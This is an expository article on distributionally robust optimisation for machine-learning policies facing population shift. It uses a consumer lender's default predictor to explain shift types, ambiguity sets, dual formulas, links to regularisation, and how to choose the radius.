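# Distributionally robust optimisation for machine-learning policies whose population changes

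## How a population can move away from the training data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of training a model, or choosing a decision rule, when future cases may not resemble those in the data. Ordinary training picks the rule with the lowest average error on past data, while DRO picks the rule that does best under the worst distribution in a chosen set, called the ambiguity set. The idea comes from operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. DRO is attractive in machine learning because models stay in use long after their builders collected the data, and populations change in the meantime. Sometimes the model itself causes the change, because people who learn how a score works adjust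 to it.

### A lender and its default predictor

A consumer lender, for example, has records of past applicants. Each record z contains features x (income, debts, number of open credit cards) and an outcome y, which is 1 if the applicant defaulted and 0 otherwise. The lender fits a formula with parameters θ that predicts the probability of default from x. Once that formula sets interest rates or decides who gets a loan, it is a policy, meaning a deployed rule that turns what the lender knows about a case into a prediction or an action.

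Loss is the penalty on one case. The squared loss for a forecast of 0.2 is 0.8² = 0.64 if the applicant defaults and 0.2² = 0.04 if the applicant repays. Risk is the average loss over a distribution of cases. In a population where 20% default, forecasting 0.2 for everyone has a risk of 0.16. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), finds the θ that minimises the average loss on the n training records, (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ; θ).

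If the default rate rises to 30% after deployment, the risk of the old forecast climbs from 0.16 to 0.22. The best single forecast for the new population, 0.3, would still have a risk of 0.21. Five-sixths of the increase therefore comes from the population becoming harder to predict, and one-sixth from the outdated policy. This makes a rise in loss after deployment a poor guide to how much loss a better training method could have prevented.

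### Four kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the policy is applied to. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which factor of the joint distribution of features and outcomes changes, and its four categories also apply to lending.

The mix of groups can change. Say half the lender's applicants are salaried and default at 10%, and half are self-employed and default at 30%. A new broker brings in more self-employed applicants, who now make up three-quarters of the total. The overall default rate rises from 20% to 25%, although neither group's default rate has changed.

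In a covariate shift, the distribution of features changes while the relation between features and default stays the same. Suppose the lender starts advertising at universities. Applicants become younger and poorer, but those with a given income and debts default as often as before. A formula that was right for every income stays right, but one that was only roughly right and fitted mostly to people in mid-career may do badly on students.

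A label shift changes the base rate of default. For example, a large employer might close and defaults might rise from 20% to 30%, while defaulters as a group still look just like past defaulters, and repayers like past repayers. By Bayes' rule, every applicant's odds of default rise by the same factor, (0.3/0.7)/(0.2/0.8), or about 1.7. An applicant who previously had a 50% chance of default now has a 63% chance. The old policy still ranks applicants in the right order but understates every applicant's risk.

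Last, the relation between features and outcome can change, which is called concept shift. If interest rates rise, a household that could manage its debts last year may no longer cope, so the same application now carries a different risk. Evidence on tabular data suggests that this is the kind of shift to worry about. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that concept shift was the most prevalent. Five datasets are not many, but the finding matters because benchmarks had mostly looked at covariate shift.

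The kind of shift a lender sees depends partly on what it records. If the application form doesn't ask about employment, the broker's new customers appear as a change in the relation between recorded characteristics and default. Applicants who look the same on paper used to default at 20% and now default at 25%. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) describes a similar change in securitised American subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. As securitisation grew, lenders had an incentive to make loans that rated well on the characteristics they reported to investors, even when unreported information suggested a worse borrower. Over time, they set interest rates using only the reported variables.

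### External and policy-caused shifts

Rajan and his co-authors describe this as a case of the Lucas critique, the warning from economics that a statistical relation may fail once people respond to its use. Shifts can also be sorted by cause. An external shift, such as a recession, would have happened whatever policy the lender deployed. A policy-caused shift, which the literature calls performative, results from the deployment, as when applicants close credit cards because having many lowers their score.

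The cause of a shift does not determine whether it is covariate shift or concept shift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that model-induced drift can take either form. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy and a change of loan policy as two common examples of concept shift in credit. Of these, only the change of loan policy could be the lender's own decision.

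Applicants can change their features without changing their risk. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) notes that FICO scores, the standard American credit scores, use features that applicants can game, such as the number of open bank accounts. This can also happen without trickery. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) retells the case of two people with equal incomes, card debts and credit limits who each received a $1,200 stimulus cheque. One put all of it towards the card debt, while the other put half towards the debt and saved the rest. The first person then had a higher score, though the two were arguably equally likely to repay a loan.

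A policy can also change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it judges them risky, which makes them more likely to default.

External and policy-caused shifts can leave identical records. Suppose half of applicants hold few cards and default at 10%, while half hold many and default at 30%. The lender deploys a score that penalises holding many cards, and half of the many-card applicants close some but still default at 30%. Three-quarters of applicants now hold few cards, and their default rate is 16.7% because a third of them used to hold many. The lender would have the same records if there were no score and card issuers had instead closed the same applicants' spare accounts ahead of a recession.

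In both cases, retraining would put less weight on the number of cards. If the issuers closed the accounts, the population does not change in response, so the new policy fits it. But if applicants closed them to improve their scores, retraining reduces the benefit of doing so. Some applicants will then stop closing accounts, and the population will change again.

Real loan data show the same ambiguity. *CredWise* (2026) compared loans from 2017 and 2018 with those from 2007 to 2016, using the population stability index, a common credit-scoring measure of how far a feature's histogram has moved. For the share of available revolving credit that borrowers use, the index rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) treats anything above 0.25 as meaningful drift. Economic hardship would move that feature, but so would borrowers paying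 down cards before applying. In their credit simulation, Perdomo and colleagues class it as a feature that applicants can adjust. *CredWise* states that its drift analysis does not establish the cause.

Waiting for outcomes is of limited help. Defaults take time to appear, and the FICO data in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* count a person as defaulting if a payment is at least 90 days late within the following 18 to 24 months. Until then the lender sees only features, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) holds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish a change in the base rate from a covariate shift. Even once outcomes arrive, the lender may be unable to identify the cause of a change. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved that if one deterministic policy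 was in force throughout, the effect of its predictions on outcomes cannot in general be separated from the direct effect of the features, because the same features always received the same prediction. Some randomness in the predictions removes this obstacle. Coarse predictions can also help. If a lender uses three interest bands, for example, applicants on either side of a cut-off are nearly alike but pay different rates.

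*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for policy-caused drift that deliberately varies the predictions. The method divides a feature's range into bands and assigns each band a prediction, regardless of what the model would predict. After a set period it swaps the assignments and checks whether the number of cases in each band follows the predictions. A lender using this method would have to misprice some loans deliberately. On synthetic data, the method detected policy-caused drift, with false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs, but it became less effective as the ordinary model handled more of the cases.

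Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, found in simulations that drifts with different causal origins leave distinct patterns. But those origins are different parts of the data-generating process, such as a confounder or the mechanism behind the outcome. In the card example, the same part changes in the same way and only the reason differs, so no pattern distinguishes the two cases. Most shifts will also be caused partly by the policy and partly by other things. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the population as a mixture in which one part responds to the deployed policy and the rest drifts for other reasons.

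### Three distances between distributions

DRO usually guards against every distribution within some distance of the training data, so the choice of distance determines which shifts it covers. Let P be the old distribution and Q the new one, and let p and q be the probabilities of a case under each. Three distances matter most, and Kuhn and colleagues define all of them in general form. For two outcomes, they reduce to short sums. Suppose again that the default rate rises from 20% to 30%.

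The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of how much more common each case has become and averages it over the new population:

KL(Q, P) = Σ q ln(q/p) = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ 0.028

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, and swapping P and Q gives 0.026. The population stability index is the sum of the divergences in both directions, computed over the bins of a histogram.

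The chi-square divergence squares the relative change in each case's probability and averages over the old population:

χ²(Q, P) = Σ (q − p)²/p = 0.1²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.8 = 0.0625

Wasserstein-1 distance works differently. Picture both distributions as piles of sand. The distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it travels. If repayment sits at 0 and default at 1, a tenth of the sand has to travel a distance of 1:

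W₁(Q, P) = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The differences become large when a case was rare or absent in the old data. Suppose nearly all past applicants held two cards and now 1% hold three.

| Change in the share of one outcome | KL | Chi-square | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 0.028 | 0.0625 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% to 1% | 0.036 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| 0% to 1% | infinite | infinite | 0.01 |

Measured by chi-square, the shift in which a rare case becomes less rare is about sixteen times larger than the jump in defaults, but measured by Wasserstein distance it is ten times smaller. In the bottom row, p is zero where q is not, so KL contains the logarithm of 0.01/0 and chi-square contains a division by zero. Both are infinite however few the new applicants are. Wasserstein distance stays finite because the probability only has to move from two cards to three. If the new applicants held twelve cards,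 Wasserstein distance would rise to 0.1, while KL and chi-square would still be infinite.

A training set is a finite list, and if it records income to the penny, almost every future applicant is missing from it. A KL or chi-square ball around that list, whatever its radius, contains only reweightings of people the lender has already seen. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) gives this limitation as one reason to prefer Wasserstein distance. With Wasserstein distance, someone has to decide how far apart two applicants are, for instance how much income counts for as much as one extra card, and the results depend on that decision. KL and chi-square don't require this choice, and they suit a change in the mix of groups already in the data.

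### What a robust method has to beat

DRO could serve as a baseline that more specialised methods should beat, because it needs no model of how the population will move. It requires an assumption about how far the population might move, but not about the direction. A specialised method might, for example, estimate how applicants respond to a score. If a policy trained with an elaborate model of applicants' behaviour does not outperform one trained without it, the model does not justify its added complexity.

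Two simpler alternatives to DRO are ordinary training done once and periodic retraining on fresh data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call retraining the tried heuristic for all sorts of distribution shift. Retraining requires no ambiguity set or radius, but it needs new outcomes and reacts only after the population has moved. Lee and Zrnic conclude that retraining on the latest data works when the shift is mild but fails when shifts are unpredictable.

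On loan data, retraining a model regularly can work substantially better than training it once. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million loans to compare a model trained once on loans from before 2010 with one retrained every year on the previous three years. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, where guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over 2010 to 2018, the static model scored 0.608 and the retrained one 0.661. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of retraining, because the model for 2015 learned from loans issued as late as 2014, and a real lender at the start of 2015 would not yet know how many of those would default. Even so, a robust policy that beats only the static model has beaten the weaker of the two baselines.

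## Training for the worst distribution in a set

DRO commits to a policy before the population moves. It solves

min over θ, max over Q in U: E_Q[ℓ(z; θ)]

where U is the ambiguity set and E_Q[ℓ(z; θ)] is the risk of policy θ under the distribution Q. Kuhn and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum game with two moves. The designer picks θ. An imagined opponent, whom they call nature, then picks the distribution in U on which that θ does worst.

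Suppose the lender makes one forecast f for everyone and thinks the default rate, now 20%, could be anywhere between 10% and 30%. A chi-square ball of radius 0.0625 around today's rate contains exactly these rates. If the rate turns out to be q, the squared-error risk is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f². For any forecast below 0.5, this risk rises with q, so the opponent picks 30%. The forecast f = 0.3 minimises the worst-case risk at 0.21, compared with 0.22 for the old forecast of 0.2. If the default rate stays at 20%, the robust forecast has a risk of 0.17, compared with 0.16 for the old one.

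The order of moves makes no difference here. If the opponent had to commit first, it would still pick 30%, and the designer would still answer with 0.3. Kuhn and colleagues explain that where such an equilibrium exists, the robust policy is also the ordinary best policy for one distribution, called the least favourable distribution. DRO then amounts to ordinary training on pessimistically chosen data.

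### From inventories to machine learning

In Scarf's newsvendor problem of 1958, the opponent could pick any distribution of demand with the given mean and variance. Early DRO mostly used sets of this kind. But very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so the opponent can pick one that ample data would rule out. Kuhn and colleagues credit Ben-Tal and co-authors (2013), among others, with the alternative of using all distributions within some radius of a reference distribution, usually the training data. At radius zero, DRO becomes ordinary training.

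Ben-Tal and his co-authors used divergences to measure how close distributions are. Wasserstein balls were harder to use because the best method then available relied on slow global optimisation. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that for many losses the problem reduces to a finite convex program, which standard software can solve.

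Much of this work addressed sampling error. The population stays the same, but the designer sees only a finite sample of it, so the radius can shrink as data accumulate. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead kept the radius fixed to guard against a change in the population. A lender facing a recession needs a fixed radius, because more pre-recession records do not bring the new population closer to the old one.

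### Four ambiguity sets

A divergence ball lets the opponent reweight the training records. Let wᵢ be the weight on record i, with 1 meaning no change. In a chi-square ball of radius ρ, the weights are non-negative, they average 1, and the average of (wᵢ − 1)² is at most ρ. The broker who raised the self-employed from half of applicants to three-quarters gave them a weight of 1.5 and salaried applicants a weight of 0.5. The average of (wᵢ − 1)² is then 0.25, so the ball covers this shift if ρ is at least 0.25.

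The opponent can also put more weight on defaulters, because each record includes the outcome. The ball therefore covers changes in the base rate as well as covariate shift, and Duchi and Namkoong note that this makes it more conservative than most methods for adapting a model to a known target population. But none of the distributions in the ball include new kinds of applicant.

Conditional value at risk, a measure borrowed from finance, instead limits the opponent by capping each record's weight at 1/α. This is the same as letting the opponent pick any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the population, so the worst-case risk is the average loss in the worst such subgroup. The designer must choose the subgroup's minimum size but does not need to know who is in it.

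That generality has a drawback, because the opponent can also define subgroups by their outcomes. Suppose that the lender again gives every applicant the same forecast, that 20% of applicants default, and that α is 0.2. For any forecast below 0.5, the worst subgroup is the defaulters. The lender can reduce the worst-case risk only by raising the forecast to 0.5, where defaulters and repayers have the same loss. The resulting forecast gives no information about any applicant's risk of default. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, acknowledge a similar problem in classification, where the worst-case distribution can consist entirely of misclassified cases.

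In a Wasserstein ball, the opponent can move cases to new values, but the average distance moved is limited. The designer can forbid some moves by setting their distance to infinity. If changing an outcome is forbidden, the opponent can change applicants' features but cannot turn a repayer into a defaulter. The card closures described earlier fit this set well because the outcomes of the applicants who closed cards stayed the same. A quarter of all applicants closed cards, so if each closed four, the population moved an average distance of 0.25 × 4 = 1 card.

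This set lets the opponent move a few cases very far, which can raise the risk without limit. With a radius of ρ, the opponent can move a share ρ/d of the cases a distance d. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, this adds about ρ/d × d² = ρd to the risk, an amount that keeps growing with d. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use an example of this kind to show that the worst-case risk can be infinite at any positive radius. Bounding the features avoids the problem, as does a loss that grows no faster than the distance.

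The fourth set consists of all mixtures of labelled groups, and training against it is known as group DRO. The lender might label applicants as salaried or self-employed and guard against every possible mix of the two. The risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so it can never exceed the risk of the worst group. The DRO objective becomes

min over θ, max over groups k: R_k(θ)

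where R_k is the risk in group k. The opponent can no longer single out defaulters, because they are not a labelled group. The set also has no radius. In exchange, the designer has to know the relevant groups and record who belongs to them, and the set offers no protection if the default rate rises within a group.

Group DRO changes the policy only when improving the fit for one group worsens it for another. In the earlier example, salaried applicants default at 10% and the self-employed at 30%. A lender using group DRO and restricted to one forecast for everyone would choose 0.3. If the forecast can depend on employment, ordinary training already gives 0.1 for salaried applicants and 0.3 for the self-employed. Each is the best possible forecast for its group, so group DRO can't improve on them.

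A divergence ball can replace group labels when they are missing. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if every group makes up at least a share α of the population, the worst-case risk over a chi-square ball of radius (1/α − 1)² is at least as high as the risk of any group. For α = 0.2, this radius is 16, but a radius of 1/α − 1 = 4 is enough. The ratio of a case's weight in a group to its weight in the whole population is at most 1/α. Because this ratio averages 1 over the population, its average square is at most 1/α, and the chi-square divergence is that average square minus 1.

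### An 80/20 population

Consider a policy with a loss of 0.1 on 80% of cases and 0.5 on the other 20%. The mean loss is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.16. In a chi-square ball, the opponent does best by making the weights rise in a straight line with the loss:

wᵢ = 1 + √ρ × (ℓᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

These weights average 1 and use the whole radius. The resulting risk is the mean plus √ρ times the standard deviation, or 0.18 + 0.16√ρ. Each easy case has a weight of 1 − 0.5√ρ, which reaches zero at ρ = 4. Beyond that point the formula would require negative weights, so it no longer applies.

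| Radius ρ | Weight on an easy case | Weight on a hard case | Hard cases as share of population | Worst-case risk | Mean + √ρ × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 40% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.66 |

At ρ = 4, the opponent has replaced the whole population with hard cases. A larger radius does not raise the worst-case loss, because reweighting cannot push the average above the highest loss in the data. Conditional value at risk with α = 0.2 gives the same loss of 0.5, because the hard cases make up exactly a fifth of the population.

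### From a million weights to one number

The opponent's problem is easy when there are only two kinds of case, but with the 1.35 million loans in Rahman and Tabassum's study, the opponent would have to choose 1.35 million weights every time the designer changed θ. Duality, a standard optimisation technique, replaces that search with a search over a single number. The argument for the chi-square ball takes only a few steps.

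Hold θ fixed and pick any number η. Because the weights average 1, subtracting η from every loss lowers the weighted average by exactly η:

average of wᵢℓᵢ = η + average of wᵢ(ℓᵢ − η)

Now replace every negative value of ℓᵢ − η by zero, and write the result as (ℓᵢ − η)₊. As the weights are never negative, the right-hand side can only increase. Next, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Since the weights average 1 and the average of (wᵢ − 1)² is at most ρ, the average of wᵢ² is at most 1 + ρ. The opponent therefore cannot achieve a risk above

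η + √(1 + ρ) × √(average of (ℓᵢ − η)₊²)

This holds for every η, so the lowest of these bounds holds too. At that η, the opponent can actually reach the bound by making each weight proportional to (ℓᵢ − η)₊. Hence

worst-case risk = min over η: η + √(1 + ρ) × √(average of (ℓᵢ − η)₊²)

The formula no longer contains the weights. In the 80/20 population at ρ = 1, the best η is 0.02. The losses exceed it by 0.08 and 0.48, a ratio of one to six, which matches the weights of 0.5 and 3 in the table. The formula gives 0.02 + 0.32 = 0.34, as before. At ρ = 4, the best η is 0.1, which equals the loss on the easy cases, so they contribute nothing.

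Anyone who implements the formula should check the constant. Duchi and Namkoong define the chi-square divergence with a factor of one half, so their constant is √(1 + 2ρ). Hashimoto and colleagues use the same constant but define the divergence without the half. In the example at ρ = 1, this mismatch would raise the worst-case risk from 0.34 to 0.41.

The KL problem also comes down to one number. Charge the opponent a price λ for each unit of divergence. The best weights are then proportional to e^(ℓᵢ/λ), and the requirement that they average 1 determines the constant of proportionality. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) solves this part in closed form, which leaves only λ:

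worst-case risk = min over λ > 0: λρ + λ ln(average of e^(ℓᵢ/λ))

In the 80/20 population, a KL radius of 0.38 gives λ = 0.22 and a worst-case risk of 0.34, which is the same risk as with a chi-square radius of 1. The two balls give different results in other populations. KL weights stay above zero when λ is positive, so easy cases always have some influence. But the weights grow exponentially with the loss, so a few extreme losses can dominate. With heavy-tailed losses, the worst-case risk over a KL ball can be infinite.

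Conditional value at risk has a similar formula, which adds (1/α) × the average of (ℓᵢ − η)₊ to η. It does not square the amount by which each loss exceeds η, so every case in the worst subgroup has the same weight, apart from ties at η.

### Training with stochastic gradients

For a fixed η, the constant √(1 + ρ) and the outer square root have no effect on which θ is best. The designer only has to minimise the average of (ℓᵢ − η)₊², which is an ordinary average over records, so the usual training software can handle it. Hashimoto and colleagues use this in the following procedure:

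1. Fix a value of η.
2. Draw a small random batch of records and compute their losses under the current θ.
3. Multiply the gradient of each record's loss by 2(ℓᵢ − η)₊, average over the batch, and move θ a small step in the opposite direction. Records with losses below η have no effect.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until θ settles, then compute the full dual formula at this θ and η.
5. Try other values of η and keep the pair with the lowest result.

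If the loss is convex in θ, the result in step 4 is a convex function of η, and a binary search finds the best value. Neural networks have no such guarantee, so the designer tunes η like any other setting. The radius affects only the choice of η. The extra computation compared with ordinary training comes mainly from repeating the run for several values of η.

Another approach computes the opponent's weights at every step and uses them to average the gradients. For problems with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 records, Duchi and Namkoong do this over the full dataset, using a fast bisection search to find the weights. *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) likewise reduces finding the weights to solving an equation in one unknown. For M records and a precision of ε, the work grows as M log(1/ε).

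Running this second approach on small batches understates the worst case. With ρ = 4 and batches of five from the 80/20 population, a third of batches contain no hard cases and have a worst-case risk of 0.1, while the rest have a worst-case risk of 0.5. The average over batches is 0.37, although the worst-case risk in the full population is 0.5. Fixing η first avoids this bias.

Wasserstein problems need different methods because finding the worst distribution requires a search over new feature values as well as weights. The convex programs of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn cover losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions, and some are linear programs. Duchi and Namkoong consider these tractable cases restrictive and give this as a reason to prefer divergence balls for large learning problems. With labelled groups, finding the worst distribution only requires comparing a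 few averages.

### Robustness as regularisation

Regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training objective to discourage overfitting, is much older than modern DRO but closely related to it. In the 80/20 example up to ρ = 4, the worst-case risk is exactly the mean loss plus a penalty on the spread of losses. Kuhn and colleagues prove that for a chi-square ball the penalised version is never lower than the worst-case risk. The two are equal as long as the straight-line weights are non-negative. For a small enough radius and bounded losses, other smooth divergences give nearly the same penalty. With KL, for example, it is about √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the losses.

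This is usually called a variance penalty, although the formula uses the standard deviation. Where the two methods differ, DRO behaves better than the penalty. At ρ = 9, the penalised objective in the 80/20 population is 0.66. If the designer made the policy worse for the easy cases, raising their loss from 0.1 to 0.3, the mean loss would rise to 0.34 but the standard deviation would fall to 0.08, so the objective would improve to 0.58. DRO never rewards such a change, because its weights cannot be negative. It also keeps a convex training problem convex, whereas a variance penalty can make even simple problems computationally intractable.

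Training against a Wasserstein ball penalises how sharply the loss changes when the case changes. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein-1 ball of radius ρ is at most the mean loss plus ρ times the loss's Lipschitz constant. This constant is the most the loss can change per unit of distance. The bound is exact if the loss is convex and the data can take any value.

In a linear model, this often becomes a penalty on the size of θ. Suppose the lender predicts default from the number of cards alone, the score rises by 0.05 per card, and the loss is the absolute error. Adding or removing one card then changes an applicant's loss by at most 0.05. The card closures above moved the population a distance of one card, so they could raise the average loss by at most 0.05. A smaller weight on cards would lower this limit. Jia, Wang and colleagues identify a fairly general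 setting in which DRO is equivalent to Tikhonov regularisation, a classical penalty on the size of θ (*Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, 2024).

Anyone who trains a linear model with an absolute-error loss and a penalty on the size of θ is thus using a form of DRO, often without knowing it. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball whose radius is the penalty's coefficient. DRO lets the designer interpret that coefficient as the size of a shift, such as a number of cards, and compare it with past shifts. Its more distinctive results come from ambiguity sets that do not reduce to a standard penalty, such as those in group DRO and divergence balls large enough that the easiest cases get zero weight.

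Robust training sometimes leads to the same policy as ordinary training. Duchi and Namkoong give the example of a linear regression in which the model is correct and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. The true θ then minimises the worst-case risk over divergence balls of every radius, though with limited data DRO may estimate it less precisely than ordinary least squares. This kind of robust training can help more when the model is too simple to fit everyone at once. Even then, the relevant comparison is with ordinary training that uses a well-tuned regularisation penalty. If the comparison omits the penalty, some of the gains attributed to DRO may be ones that regularisation would also have produced.

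## What the worst-case guarantee requires

The guarantee that DRO offers follows in one step. Let Q be the distribution of applicants that the lender meets after deploying policy θ, including any changes that θ itself causes. If Q lies in the ambiguity set U, then

E_Q[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ max over Q′ in U: E_Q′[ℓ(z; θ)]

because Q is one of the distributions that the opponent could have picked. If the lender has also estimated the right-hand side accurately, it knows a figure that the risk in use will not exceed.

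The guarantee caps a policy's risk but does not show that the policy is the best one available. The lender who guarded against default rates between 10% and 30% chose a forecast of 0.3, with a worst-case risk of 0.21. If the default rate falls to 10%, this forecast has a risk of 0.13, which is well below the cap, but the ordinary forecast of 0.2 would have had a risk of 0.10. Every policy also has a cap, however the lender trained it. The ordinary forecast's cap is 0.22, and DRO only finds the policy with the lowest cap. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that DRO does not guarantee a better result than ordinary training for shifts other than the worst one.

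### Estimating the worst case from a sample

The lender has n records rather than the whole population, so it computes the worst case over a ball around the records. Duchi and Namkoong bound the resulting error when losses are bounded. For a chi-square ball and a single policy fixed in advance, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, whatever the number of features. But the constants are large. With 1.35 million loans, losses between 0 and 1, a radius of 4 and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of 0.53, so the theorem is more useful for showing how fast the error shrinks than for calculating a cap.

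Divergences that penalise extreme weights less than chi-square need more data. If the penalty grows with the weight to the power 1.5 instead of 2, the error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/3), and Duchi and Namkoong prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. Halving the error then takes eight times as many records instead of four. The worst-case risk is hard to estimate because it depends on rare, high losses. With 1,000 records and α = 0.01, for example, an estimate of conditional value at risk uses only the ten highest losses.

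The worst-case risk estimated on the training records is too low, because training picks the θ that looks best on those records. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call this the optimiser's curse and note that it occurs even when the population stays the same. Recomputing the worst-case risk on records held back from training removes this bias.

### Two uses of the radius

As explained earlier, a radius that covers only sampling error can shrink as records accumulate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that if extreme values are rare enough, a Wasserstein-1 ball around N records contains the population with probability at least 1 − β when its radius is

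ρ = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/m)

Here m is the number of dimensions in a record, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and the formula holds for m above 2 and large enough N. Halving the radius takes 2^m times as many records, which is 1,024 times as many for ten dimensions.

This radius is larger than necessary. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that the guarantee can hold even when the population lies outside the ball, because the population's risk can still be below the ball's maximum. For example, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that a KL ball around a sample never contains a population with a continuous distribution. Yet according to Duchi and Namkoong, divergence balls whose radius shrinks as 1/n give valid confidence bounds on the population's risk.

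Later researchers therefore analysed the risk directly, since it is a single number however many features a record has. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) takes this approach to avoid the dependence on dimension. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, proved that a radius of order 1/√n is enough for a wide range of bounded problems, including neural networks. Halving the radius then requires four times as many records in any dimension. But their theorem requires the number of records to exceed a multiple of the number of model parameters, so it is probably of little use for networks with far more parameters than records.

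A radius meant to cover a real shift has to stay fixed, and its size cannot be determined from the training data alone. If two lenders have identical records but only one is about to face a recession, any rule that computes a radius from those records gives both lenders the same one. Cross-validation, which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend in practice, has the same limitation. With random splits, it compares samples from the same old population, so it can only find a good radius for sampling error.

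One radius can serve both purposes. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, used the Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages squared distances. They proved that, with high probability, the worst-case risk computed from the records caps the risk under every Q with

W₂²(P, Q) ≤ ρ(ρ − ρₙ)

where P is the old population and ρₙ is of order 1/√n. If ρₙ is a tenth of ρ, the guarantee covers shifts of up to about 95% of ρ. The result also has an upper limit. Above a critical radius, the opponent can move every case to the point where some policy has its highest loss. The worst-case risk of that policy is then simply the maximum loss, whatever the data.

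Covering the shift does not guarantee an advantage over ordinary training. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) bound how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the new population. For ordinary training, the bound includes the Lipschitz constant L times the Wasserstein-1 distance between the old and new populations. For DRO, only the part of that distance beyond the radius ρ counts, but the bound gains a penalty that grows with ρ and can be as large as Lρ. In their worked example, DRO makes the same decision as ordinary training at every radius below 1, and its bound is no better for large shifts and worse for small ones.

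### A radius from the size of the smallest group

A fact about the population can sometimes determine the radius. If every group makes up at least a share α of the lender's applicants, the chi-square radius of 1/α − 1 derived earlier covers every group and every mix of groups. For α = 0.2 this radius is 4, and no smaller radius is guaranteed to cover every group. A group that makes up exactly a fifth of the population and shares no cases with the others has a density, relative to the whole population, of 5 on that fifth and 0 elsewhere. Its chi-square divergence from the population is therefore 0.2 × (5 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 1)² = 4.

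Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of (1/α − 1)², which is 16 when α = 0.2, rather than 4. Their proof replaces (r − 1)² by 16 everywhere, although at most a fifth of the population can have a value that high. For a group that makes up more than half the population, their formula gives too small a radius. With a share of 0.8, it gives 0.0625, but the group's divergence can be 0.25. This is not a problem if α is the share of the smallest of several groups.

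The choice between 4 and 16 can matter a great deal. If a policy has a loss of 0.1 on 95% of cases and 0.5 on the other 5%, the high-loss cases make up a quarter of the worst fifth of the population, so the average loss there is 0.2.

| Ambiguity set | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|
| Conditional value at risk, α = 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Chi-square ball, ρ = 4 | 0.29 |
| Chi-square ball, ρ = 16 | 0.47 |
| Chi-square ball, ρ = 32 | 0.50 |

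The last row reflects the mismatched constant mentioned earlier, which turns a radius of 16 into 32 in Hashimoto and colleagues' training formula. If the lender knows only the smallest share, conditional value at risk matches that knowledge exactly. Hashimoto and colleagues chose the chi-square ball because it is easy to optimise and did better than other divergence balls in their experiments.

A radius of 4 is already large, because if 20% of applicants default today, the ball includes a population in which everyone defaults. Knowing the group sizes justifies the radius only for changes in the mix of groups. If a recession might raise the default rate within every group, the lender needs another reason to believe the radius is large enough.

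### Past shifts and fresh samples

The lender could measure how far its population moved in earlier years and use the largest move as its radius. Eleven yearly cohorts give it ten moves. If next year's move is drawn in the same way as those ten, it has a one in eleven chance of exceeding them all. Without that assumption, past moves may be a misleading guide. In the *CredWise* loans, the stability index for revolving credit use more than tripled between 2017 and 2018, so a radius based on the 2017 figure would have been far too small a year later.

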